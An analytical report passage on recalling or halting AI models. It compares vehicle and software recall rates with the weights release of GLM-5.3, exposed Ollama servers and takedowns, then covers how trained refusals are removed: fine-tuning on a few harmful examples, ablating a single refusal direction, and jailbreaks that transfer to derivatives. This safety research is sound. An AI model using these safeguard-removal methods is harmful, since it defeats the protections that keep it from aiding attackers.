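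It is much less clear how many companies moved. Gartner notes that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, though a page on Kapook claims that any business with automation built on the model "lost its engine in an afternoon". Anthropic's other models kept working, and for most customers Opus 4.8 would have been the easiest replacement. None of these accounts gives the number of customers who switched to an open-weight model.

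Cohere had released North Mini Code three days before the order, under a licence that allows self-hosting, and it could run on a single data-centre processor. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code on the day of the order. Companies could use either model to continue their work, but they could not keep using Fable 5, because Anthropic had never published its weights. Self-hosting lets a customer keep using a withdrawn model only if they already have its weights.

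Changing the model behind an agent can be quick. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst describes redirecting an agent from Anthropic's models to the open-weight Kimi 2.5, which cut the cost to about a twentieth. But the analyst did this through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers, and so still depended on providers that could cut off access. To keep the agent running reliably through a suspension, the company must already have its own copy of a model, hardware that can run it at a useful speed, and tests showing that the model does the job.

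Some customers would have chosen open models anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese ones were popular in many developing countries for their mix of price and performance. Later growth in their use therefore doesn't show how many people wanted protection from another suspension. The June evidence suggests only that companies value the power to resist a halt, and that open-weight models give them part of it, usually with some loss of ability.

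### Servers left open to the internet

Local control also depends on how well owners look after their machines. The largest survey so far covers Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and many owners do this, some perhaps without realising the effect.

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, scanned for these open servers over 293 days with Censys, a firm that maps the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 different servers in 130 countries, and The Hacker News (2026) puts a little over 30% of them in China. Many were online only briefly, and the scans found 36% of the servers just once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity, and that number is a better guide than the total to how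 many were open at any one time.

Just over 48% of these servers advertised tool calling, the ability to use other programs, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. The figure probably overstates the danger, because a server can support tool calling without being connected to anything sensitive. The researchers also found at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety limits. The true number is probably higher, because they could see only the instructions that servers revealed.

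Newer figures are patchy. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* reports a researcher's count from April 2026 and compares it with the 1,139 servers that Cisco's security team found in September 2025, calling this a 22-fold increase. But SentinelLABS had been finding many thousands of open servers during 2025, so most of the increase probably comes from a different search method. The April count is close to SentinelLABS's core of 23,000. Together, the two surveys suggest that the number of open servers stayed fairly stable, with no sign that owners had secured them.

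The scans can find only exposed servers, so they cannot show what share of owners are careless. Nobody knows how many people run Ollama safely behind a firewall. Still, tens of thousands of open servers are enough to attract attackers. The security firm GreyNoise set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Most of the attackers seemed to be looking for weaknesses to use later.

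A stranger who finds an open server can use its model to write spam or phishing emails at the owner's expense. The owner can stop this at once after noticing it, but may have little reason to look. Unlike Yue, who was losing her own emails, the owner may lose only some electricity while other people receive the spam. Outsiders who notice the abuse often can't warn the owner. SentinelLABS could not classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, and many others were on home internet connections, where a security team usually has no authority to act.

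These are failures of carelessness, and better default settings and warnings could reduce them. Neither would help against owners who intend harm.

### Many switches instead of one

Defenders of open weights reply that central control has a worse weakness. If only one company can shut a model down, one mistake, one hostile government or one inattentive security team affects everybody. The June suspension and OpenAI's slow response in July both support this argument.

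When many independent owners run copies of a model, no single failure or order can disable them all. SentinelLABS worries about exposed servers but accepts that open weights allow research and flexibility that hosted services can't match.

This argument is strong on abuse of power but weaker on faults in the models, because many owners rely on the same models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure SentinelLABS used, and 48% of the servers had a model in the same compressed format. If an attacker found a way to hijack models in that format, a large share of the servers could be vulnerable at once, and each owner would have to learn of the problem and fix it separately.

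## What recalls of software and other products achieve

Makers of cars, phones and software have often repaired products they no longer hold, and some have recorded how often this works. A recall means withdrawing a product already in users' hands, or repairing it there. In some recalls the maker withdraws or repairs one unit in eight within the first year or so, and in others every unit. Much of the difference depends on how much the owner has to do.

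### Five steps and a completion rate

A recall takes five steps. Somebody has to find the fault, identify who has the product, notify them, supply a remedy, and check that the remedy has reached the product.

US rules for car recalls cover most of this sequence. A carmaker has five working days to report a safety defect to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. It writes to owners within 60 days, usually using addresses from state registration records, and pays for the repair. It then reports how many cars it has repaired, every quarter for two years and once a year for three more. But federal law does not require individual owners to have a recalled car repaired, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

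The usual measure of a recall's success is the completion rate, r. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) calculates it by dividing the number of repaired vehicles by the number recalled, excluding those that were exported, stolen or scrapped. If N recalled units are in use, N(1 − r) remain unrepaired. A 70% completion rate on one million units leaves 300,000 unrepaired. The size of the recall matters as much as the rate, since a 99% completion rate on 100 million units still leaves one million unrepaired.

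The rate is also an imperfect measure. NHTSA relies on the makers' own counts and cannot verify them. Its figures normally date from the fifth quarter after the remedy became available, but the rates for some recalls keep rising for years. A car counts as repaired once it has received the remedy, even if the remedy turns out not to work.

### Cars and phones that owners have to bring in

Most car recalls require the owner to take the car to a dealer. Of the vehicles that major makers recalled in the United States between 2010 and 2022, 61% had been repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall. The yearly rate ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022. NHTSA's data for the whole period cover about 336 million recalled vehicles, counting a car once for each recall that includes it. At a 61% repair rate, roughly 130 million of those repairs were still outstanding at the fifth quarter.

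Recalled cars are much more likely to be repaired if they are new. In recalls from 2018 to 2022 that included no car more than three years old, the completion rate was 84%. It was about 63% where the oldest car was four to nine years old, and 34% where it was ten or more. (NHTSA's summary table reverses the last two figures, but its detailed figures for each model year fit only this order.) Owners of new cars still go to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer knows how to reach them. Older cars have often changed hands, so the recall letter may go to a previous owner.

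Recalled cars are also less likely to be repaired when the remedy is delayed. About 80% are repaired when owners hear within 60 days that a remedy is available, but the rate is nearer 50% when they have to wait a year. GAO found that owners who cannot get the parts become frustrated or lose interest. It also found that owners weigh the inconvenience of the repair against how dangerous they think the fault is, so a recall for a seat problem gets a weaker response than one for a fuel leak.

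The recall of air bags made by the Japanese company Takata shows that persistence can greatly raise a low completion rate. Takata's inflators can explode, and they had killed 27 people in the United States by late 2023. The recall covered 67 million air bags in cars from 19 makers, and some of the cars were up to 20 years old. Mercedes-Benz's average completion rate by the fifth quarter was only 12% in its Takata recalls, compared with 70% in its others. NHTSA then made the carmakers coordinate their efforts. They contacted owners at least once a month by letter, phone and social media, offered loan cars and towing, and sent mechanics to people's homes. Some got state motor-vehicle departments to send the letters, because people pay more attention to those. According to GAO, the affected makers eventually reached almost 80%, but this took years, and the remaining fifth amounts to more than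 13 million air bags.

Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7 began with an appeal to owners and ended with the company disabling the phones remotely. In September 2016, Samsung recalled one million of the phones in the United States after 92 reports of overheating batteries, 26 of which involved burns (Fortune, 2016). Less than two weeks later, it had recovered 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). Some of the replacement phones then caught fire too, and Samsung abandoned the model in October.

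According to Weiss (2016), in *Samsung*, about 85% of Galaxy Note 7 phones had been returned by early November 2016, and Samsung was sending out an update that limited charging to 60% of battery capacity. In December, with more than 93% of the American phones back, Samsung announced a harsher update that would stop the rest from charging or working as phones. By 11 January 2017 the return rate was above 96%, apparently for the United States alone. Mishra (2017), in *More than 96% Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned to Samsung*, partly credits the update. That is reasonable, though Samsung was still offering refunds and financial incentives, which would have brought in some phones anyway.

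The increase in the return rate from 93% to 96% cut the number of phones still out by more than two-fifths. Samsung kept going because many phones were still missing worldwide. It had sold 3.06 million Note 7s, and PhoneArena's *Galaxy Note 7 return rate hits 90%* put the number still missing at around 300,000, three months after the trouble began. These were new, expensive phones with a full refund on offer and a fault that was in the news every day. Few recalls will have better conditions, and Samsung still needed a remote switch to deal with the last owners.

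### Repairs sent over the air

Carmakers can now make some repairs by sending an over-the-air update to the car through a mobile or home network. NHTSA officials told GAO, without giving a figure, that these recalls have very high completion rates because the owner has to do very little. ConsumerAffairs' *Tesla logged the most recall issues in 2024* reports that over-the-air updates could repair over 33% of the vehicles recalled in 2024, up from 21% the year before. Tesla resolved 99.2% of its 2024 recalls this way, while Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, did so for one of its 72 recalls, according to CarScoops. An update can't replace a cracked part, so the method suits faults in software.

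Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the easiest recalls because it owns and operates every car. In spring 2026 some of its taxis drove into freeway construction zones, including seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The next day the company restricted freeway driving. It began sending out new software on 16 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had it, so r reached 100% within two weeks. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed, covers 3,871 vehicles and states that the company did not need to notify owners or dealers.

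Such a rate does not mean the fault is fixed. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars were driving past stopped school buses. They would stop for a bus, then move off while its red lights were still flashing, because their software determined that they were blocking it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. But its cars had further incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining.

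In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). If so, later changes may have fixed the problem when the recall did not. Other carmakers have similar trouble. AutoSoftToday, an industry tracker but not an official source, calculates in *Software Recall Statistics* that makers had to redo 13.4% of software recalls in 2025.

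The freeway problem also came back. Waymo's taxis had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). On 6 November, one taxi tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California's motor-vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The same day, Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which the ban did not cover (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

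Eight days later Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One improves how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic at junctions, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no permanent remedy for that problem at the end of November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that nobody reported an injury or collision in the freeway incidents.

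For halting a machine, the pause is the more useful example. Waymo did not know how to repair the fault, but it could keep its taxis out of the situation in which the fault was dangerous while they continued to work on city streets. In April, after flooding problems, it had similarly restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a remedy. NHTSA records that every affected car had the interim update by 20 April. When cars belong to individual owners, a recall can also include a warning not to drive, but the maker depends on the owners to obey it.

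Waymo took longer to decide to use this power than to carry out the decision. Its cars kept entering closed lanes for about six weeks before the company stopped freeway rides, on the same day a regulator acted. OpenAI also had complete control of its agents in July but did not use it in time.

### Patches that users have to install

Most software makers can send users a patch at almost no cost, but users may not install it. The standard example is the WannaCry attack of 2017. Microsoft released a patch for a serious flaw in Windows on 14 March of that year. On 12 May, 59 days later, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used the flaw to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. Europol estimated that it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

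*Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital and other health trusts in England. The health service's computer agency had sent alerts in March and April telling trusts to install the patch, but nobody had made sure that each machine had it. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available and free. Some hospitals also had scanners and other equipment that ran older versions of Windows and that only the supplier could update.

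A kill switch slowed WannaCry down. Before doing anything else, the program tried to contact a certain web address, and it stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the code, found that nobody owned it and registered it. New infections fell sharply within hours. This was luck, since the attackers had put the check there themselves, and computers without the patch were still vulnerable to the next program that used the same flaw.

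Log4j is even harder to repair, because many of the people who have it do not know they do. Programmers use this free component to record what their software is doing, and it is built into thousands of other products. Its maintainers released a fixed version in December 2021, about two weeks after a security engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw to them. But they have no list of users, and each company whose product contains Log4j has to build in the new version and send it to its own customers. In 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

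People were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j four years after the flaw was disclosed. Sonatype, the company that runs the main download site for Java components, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, of which around 13%, or 40 million, were of versions with the flaw. This share isn't a completion rate, because automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. The 40 million downloads could come from far fewer machines, and many of those may be out of an attacker's reach. Nobody can calculate r for Log4j because nobody knows N.

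### Deletion by a platform or a court

The site could refuse to supply the old versions, but that would break software that depends on them. In March 2016, for example, a programmer in a dispute with the npm registry, from which programmers download JavaScript components, withdrew his packages. One of them, left-pad, was 11 lines of code. Thousands of projects needed it, many without their authors' knowledge, and people could no longer build or install those projects. The registry restored left-pad within hours and soon made it much harder for authors to withdraw a package. Copies already on people's machines kept working, because removing a file from a download site only stops new downloads.

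An app store's operator can go further if it also controls the software on the device. In March 2011 Google found more than 50 malicious apps in its Android store, which about 260,000 devices had downloaded. It removed the apps from the store, deleted them from the phones remotely, and sent the phones an update that undid the changes the apps had made. Owners did not have to do anything. But this method works only on devices that stay connected to the store and on apps the operator can recognise.

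Courts have sometimes let the police do something similar on other people's computers. In 2021 hackers broke into many thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let them back in. Many owners removed them after public warnings, but hundreds did not. That April a court in Texas allowed the FBI to enter those servers and delete one hacking group's web shells. The FBI did not install Microsoft's patch or look for other malware, so an owner who still did nothing could be hacked again.

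In a larger operation that ended in January 2025, the FBI deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,258 computers in the United States, according to the US Justice Department. French police and the security company Sekoia had gained control of the server from which PlugX received commands, including one that made it delete itself. The FBI tested this command to check that it would not affect the owners' files, obtained nine warrants, and sent it. It asked internet providers to tell the owners afterwards. The FBI did not need the owners' names or help, but the method worked only because PlugX was still contacting a server for instructions.

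### What remote control costs

An update channel that can repair every machine can also spread a fault to all of them. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But the crashed computers could not start properly, so most could not download the correction. Staff had to delete the faulty file from each of these machines by hand, as in a conventional recall where products are repaired one at a time.

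Waymo's school-bus fault and its remedy both reached the cars through software updates. In its filing, the company traced the fault to an August 2025 release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. By mid-September the release was on cars across the fleet. Makers can limit the risk of spreading a fault this way by sending an update to a few machines first and watching what happens, as Waymo did with its school-bus remedy. But this precaution delays urgent repairs, and makers are more tempted to skip it when the fault is more dangerous.

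Even a deletion that works as planned can make people angry. In July 2009 Amazon removed copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle readers because the company that had sold them did not own the rights. Amazon refunded the price, but customers had not expected a bookseller to take back a book they had paid for. A student sued over notes that the deletion had made useless. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, called the decision stupid and apologised.

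Safety is a better reason than copyright, but it does not settle every case. Samsung announced the update that would disable the last Note 7s because of the risk of fire. The American phone company Verizon at first refused to distribute it, arguing that some customers had no other phone and might need to call for help during the Christmas holidays. Verizon gave way in January.

### What separates high completion from low

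Recalls work best when the maker has a list of owners, a channel that reaches the product, a remedy that installs itself, and owners who want the remedy. Waymo has all four because it owns its cars. An ordinary carmaker's list becomes less accurate as its cars age, and it often has no channel to them. Microsoft had a channel to most Windows computers in 2017, but many organisations preferred to test patches before installing them and then fell behind. Log4j's maintainers had a good remedy but almost none of the other conditions for a successful recall.

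One strength can make up for the lack of another. The Takata recall had no channel to the air bags, so the carmakers spent years improving the list and making the repair easier. Google and the FBI did not need the owners' cooperation because they could reach the devices directly. Of the four strengths, the channel seems to matter most when time is short, because no one has to wait for each owner to act. It also does the most damage when used carelessly.

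In nearly all these cases the owner had something to gain from the recall, so the role of the owner's willingness is easy to overlook. Owners do not want an exploding air bag or a spy on their email server. Most people who ignored a recall were busy, badly informed or unconvinced, and a better letter or a free loan car could persuade some of them. Neither would persuade an owner who wants the product for its dangerous quality. A maker with a channel to the product can disable it anyway. A developer that has published a model's weights usually has neither such a channel nor a list of owners, so it can do little more than ask owners to comply.

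## Why released weights cannot be withdrawn or repaired everywhere

To recall its weights, a developer would have to find people who never gave it their names and persuade them to delete a file that still works. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because the company hesitated before publishing it and its download counts are public.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at exploiting flaws. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning real flaws into attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%. On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that this ability "developed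 faster than we expected". eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai wanted the two weeks for safety evaluations and security hardening.

Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It opened the API on 19 August, according to *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*, an article on the launch by the Chinese business site 钛媒体. Until nine days after the API opened, Z.ai had the same control over the model as any other provider of a hosted model, and could still have decided not to publish the weights.

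On 27 August Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses the company's older name, Zhipu. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 itself on the evening of 28 August, after what it called two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, dates that release three days earlier, which conflicts with Z.ai's own announcement.

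Others began changing the model at once. Unsloth put a set of compressed versions, *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, online the same day. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat worse. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, lists the full model at 1,508 gigabytes and the smallest compressed version, which is markedly worse, at 217. A 467-gigabyte version would just fit on an Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000, so a model that had seemed to need a data centre could now run, though slowly, in an office.

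By 2 September, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the full model, 74,544 of Unsloth's compressed files and 441,348 of Flash. Four days later the full model's page showed 410,074 downloads, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

These numbers do not measure how many people have the model. A cloud company may download the same file for every new machine, and such automated downloads could explain much of the jump in those four days. But one download can also supply a whole company, and Hugging Face does not count copies that people pass on by disk or through other sites.

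### A recall of GLM-5.3, step by step

Suppose Z.ai had found a dangerous fault in the model on 6 September and tried to recall it, following the same steps as a carmaker. It would have had plenty of help finding the fault, because anyone with the weights can test them. But Z.ai cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines, so it would learn of misuse there only if somebody reported it.

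Identifying the holders would be much harder. Z.ai's licence requires only companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a Z.ai security review before they sell access to the model. Everyone else may use, change and redistribute it without telling Z.ai. A developer can ask people to register before they download a model, as Meta has done with its Llama models, but its list will not include anyone who gets a copy from somebody else.

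Researchers are working on ways to trace models without a list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes patterns that a developer can hide in the weights, and tests that estimate whether one model descends from another. Some modifications defeat these methods, and mapping all the open models in circulation would be a very large project. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes such tracing a priority because prevention will sometimes fail. Tracing can help investigators work out where a suspicious model came from once they have found it, but it cannot find a copy on a private disk.

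Without a list, Z.ai could only post a warning and hope that the right people read it. It could publish a repaired version but could not install it for anyone. A weights file is data that other people's software loads. It does not contact a server for instructions, so nobody can send it a command to delete itself like the one the FBI sent to PlugX. GLM-5.3 runs without an internet connection.

Z.ai could not check the result either, because it would not know how many copies exist or how many of them their holders have repaired. Unlike the number of unrepaired cars in a car recall, the number of copies can also grow during the recall, because anyone who keeps the weights can copy them. If 4,000 people had the model and 99% of them deleted it, any one of the remaining 40 could put it back online the next day.

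Some of those 40 would probably want the fault. The skill that worried Z.ai in August is useful to both security testers and criminals, and both would learn from a recall notice that the old version is worth keeping. When Z.ai announced the model, it conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

A recall could still do some good. Many people use open-weight models through hosting providers, and a few large hosts could switch all their customers to a repaired version in a day. Companies that run their own copies would usually want to repair a fault that leaked their data or gave their customers bad advice. So a recall might protect most ordinary users from a fault that harms them, but it would do far less to protect the public from a holder who uses the model to harm others.

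### Why derivatives keep their parents' faults

A repaired version is a separate file, so copies of the old one keep working. People who have built a product on the old version may have good reason to keep it, because they have tested it and the new one could change how the product works.

Repairing the original model also does not repair its derivatives. A derivative is made from its parent's weights, usually with only small changes. Compression keeps roughly the same weights, and fine-tuning will probably not remove a fault unrelated to the new training examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which may include vulnerability to attack or an ability to get around monitoring. For example, *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a released model worked better against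 its fine-tuned derivatives than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models.

To repair the whole family, somebody has to remake each derivative from the repaired parent. This might be quick for the compressed versions of GLM-5.3, given how fast Unsloth produced the first ones, but only if their makers are still paying attention. Remaking a fine-tuned model takes longer, because its maker needs the original training examples, computing time and new tests. The maker may also have sold the model as part of a product without telling customers it was there, which leaves them in much the same position as the companies that did not know they had Log4j.

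Holders can also repair their own copies by fine-tuning them or putting a filter around them, and they can share the correction with others. But this again helps only holders who want the repair.

### Takedowns and what followed

Meta tried to withdraw a model in 2023. It had offered its LLaMA language model only to researchers whose applications it approved, but within about a week of the announcement somebody posted the weights publicly through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users' computers supply pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub, where programmers share code, but the file kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running compressed versions on laptops. In July, Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

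Meta at least had a legal basis for its notices, since it had never given the public permission to copy the model. US copyright law gives sites a strong reason to honour such notices. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that the law's rules on notices apply only to copyright. Z.ai would have a much weaker complaint, because its licence lets everyone copy and redistribute GLM-5.3. It would have to rely on the sites' goodwill or their rules about harmful content. Some developers choose a channel that nobody controls. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, according to NTIA's 2024 report.

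In August 2024, the startup Runway deleted the Hugging Face page where it had published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Runway gave no public reason. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported finding child sexual abuse images in a dataset used to train the model, and had urged sites to stop distributing versions without safeguards. But the deletion mostly inconvenienced people whose programs downloaded the model from that page, and they could switch to a copy that soon appeared elsewhere on the same site.

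The most informative case is Civitai, a site where people share small add-on models that teach an image generator a new style or subject, including a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models there for depicting identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes how users then organised to archive more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face, although its rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the person shown. Some stayed available even after later removals. According to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), Hugging Face depends on user reports and on moderating a very large number of files, so such models can stay up in obscure places.

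Takedowns make models harder to find, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them a "significant barrier" to many casual users with bad intentions, but gives no figure. The Civitai counts offer a rough clue. If the 5,000 models that reappeared were among the 34,000, about one in seven returned to public view, and the ban hid most of the rest from anyone who had not already saved them. But the two counts come from different times and may not cover the same kinds of model, and nobody knows how many private copies exist.

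Rules that apply from the start may work better than later removals. Before Civitai's ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* found almost 200 such models on Hugging Face, which already prohibited them, compared with the tens of thousands on Civitai. Some of this difference must come from the sites themselves, since Civitai attracts people who make images as a hobby and even had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models. But the rules plausibly also put off many casual uploaders. GitHub similarly argued to NTIA that most files posted online stay obscure unless a popular site helps people find them.

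Takedowns help most against harms that many casual users commit, such as making fake sexual images of classmates. A takedown that deters nine out of ten of these users prevents a great deal of harm. Takedowns do much less against a skilled group that needs only one copy of a model like GLM-5.3 and will spend an afternoon looking for it.

Sites may also remove models for reasons unrelated to safety. Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in 2022 and 2023. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that the site published no request for one removal and at first redacted the request for another.

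### Whether two weeks of testing is enough

A takedown comes too late to stop determined holders, so the developer has to find serious problems before it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes staged release, in which a developer gives progressively larger groups access and watches for problems at each stage. Once the developer publishes the weights after the last stage, it can no longer withdraw or repair the model for everyone.

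Z.ai's two-week delay was short by the standards of the field. NTIA quotes a Hugging Face researcher's estimate that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. Cornelißen judges that nobody outside the company can tell what the delay achieved. It may have been long enough to find obvious faults in the model as it stood. The testers also needed to know what other people could later make the model do, which is much harder to find out.

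GLM-5.3 is evidence of how hard it is to test released weights for what they could do after further training. Z.ai made it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published on 16 June, and every improvement came from further training. Within two months, that training had more than doubled the score on ExploitBench. Testers who spent two weeks in June on GLM-5.2 as released would have measured the lower ability, but anyone who had the weights and could train them as well as Z.ai did could have produced the higher one.

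Few holders of the weights could have done this training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it needed more practice environments than Z.ai's developers could build, so they used AI agents to build them. An ordinary criminal gang would struggle to do the same, but a government or a well-funded company might manage it. Smaller improvements, such as better tools around the model or better instructions, take far fewer resources.

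The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers test for the worst misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. But testers have to decide whose retraining to imitate. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, suggests that they first specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. Time is particularly hard to simulate for open weights, because a tester with two weeks has to imitate someone who can keep the model for years and use any technique that researchers publish in the meantime.

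A longer test would help, but no test can rule out every harmful later use. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer that waited for proof of safety would never release a model, so it has to estimate how much more capable the model might become and decide whether it could accept the result if that estimate is too low.

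There are good arguments for accepting some of this risk. Cornelißen points out that an attacker who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. That weakens the case for delay, although the commercial provider could have noticed the attacker and closed the account. Delay also hurts defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 in July.

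The usual way to weigh these arguments is by marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already allow. On this basis, NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act later, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it. NTIA also recognised that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that many small increases in risk, each acceptable when compared with the last model, can add up to a large one.

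Reassuring results can also become outdated quickly. In July, the American and British AI institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. It never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. DeepLearning.AI took this as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But in Z.ai's tests a month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models, which scored above 76%.

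Two weeks therefore seems too short for a model whose developer had just been surprised by its ability to attack software. A longer hosted stage could have let more outsiders test the model and given software makers time to repair the flaws it found. Z.ai said in August that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Epoch AI could probably have used the API to run its October test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox's security fixes. If Z.ai had not yet released the weights, it could then have blocked requests to turn such fixes into attacks while Firefox's developers found a faster way to deliver the fixes.

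## How safeguards are removed, and whether they can be made to last

Because Z.ai cannot repair every copy of GLM-5.3, much depends on whether the safeguards inside the model keep working. At the August launch, the company described three safeguards: intercepting abusive requests at the API, checking the purpose of a task while the model works on it, and training the model to refuse. According to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, a September 2026 report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, Z.ai said openly that only the training would still work once the weights were public.

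The API filter and the purpose check are outside the model, so a self-hosting user can leave them out. Removing the model's trained refusals takes some work, but a small team can do it.

### Why refusal comes off easily

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict text across trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. This later training changes how the model uses its knowledge but removes little of it.

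Safety training can change a model only superficially. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. After those words, the models behaved much as they would have without it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each depended on one simple pattern in the model's internal activity. Removing that pattern stopped the models from refusing and left nearly all their other abilities intact.

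Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce answers like those in the new examples, and a few examples of compliance can outweigh its tendency to refuse. The examples don't have to teach the dangerous subject, because the model has already learned it.

Researchers showed in 2023 that safeguards could be removed from models that are weak by today's standards. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, started with a small Llama 2 chat model that gave harmful answers to 0.3% of their forbidden requests. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the rate to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to about 80%, with no further increase at 100. The same year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the refusals from a Llama 2 model ten times larger, with 70 billion weights, using one processor and less than $200 of computing. The model then refused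 only about 1% of harmful requests.

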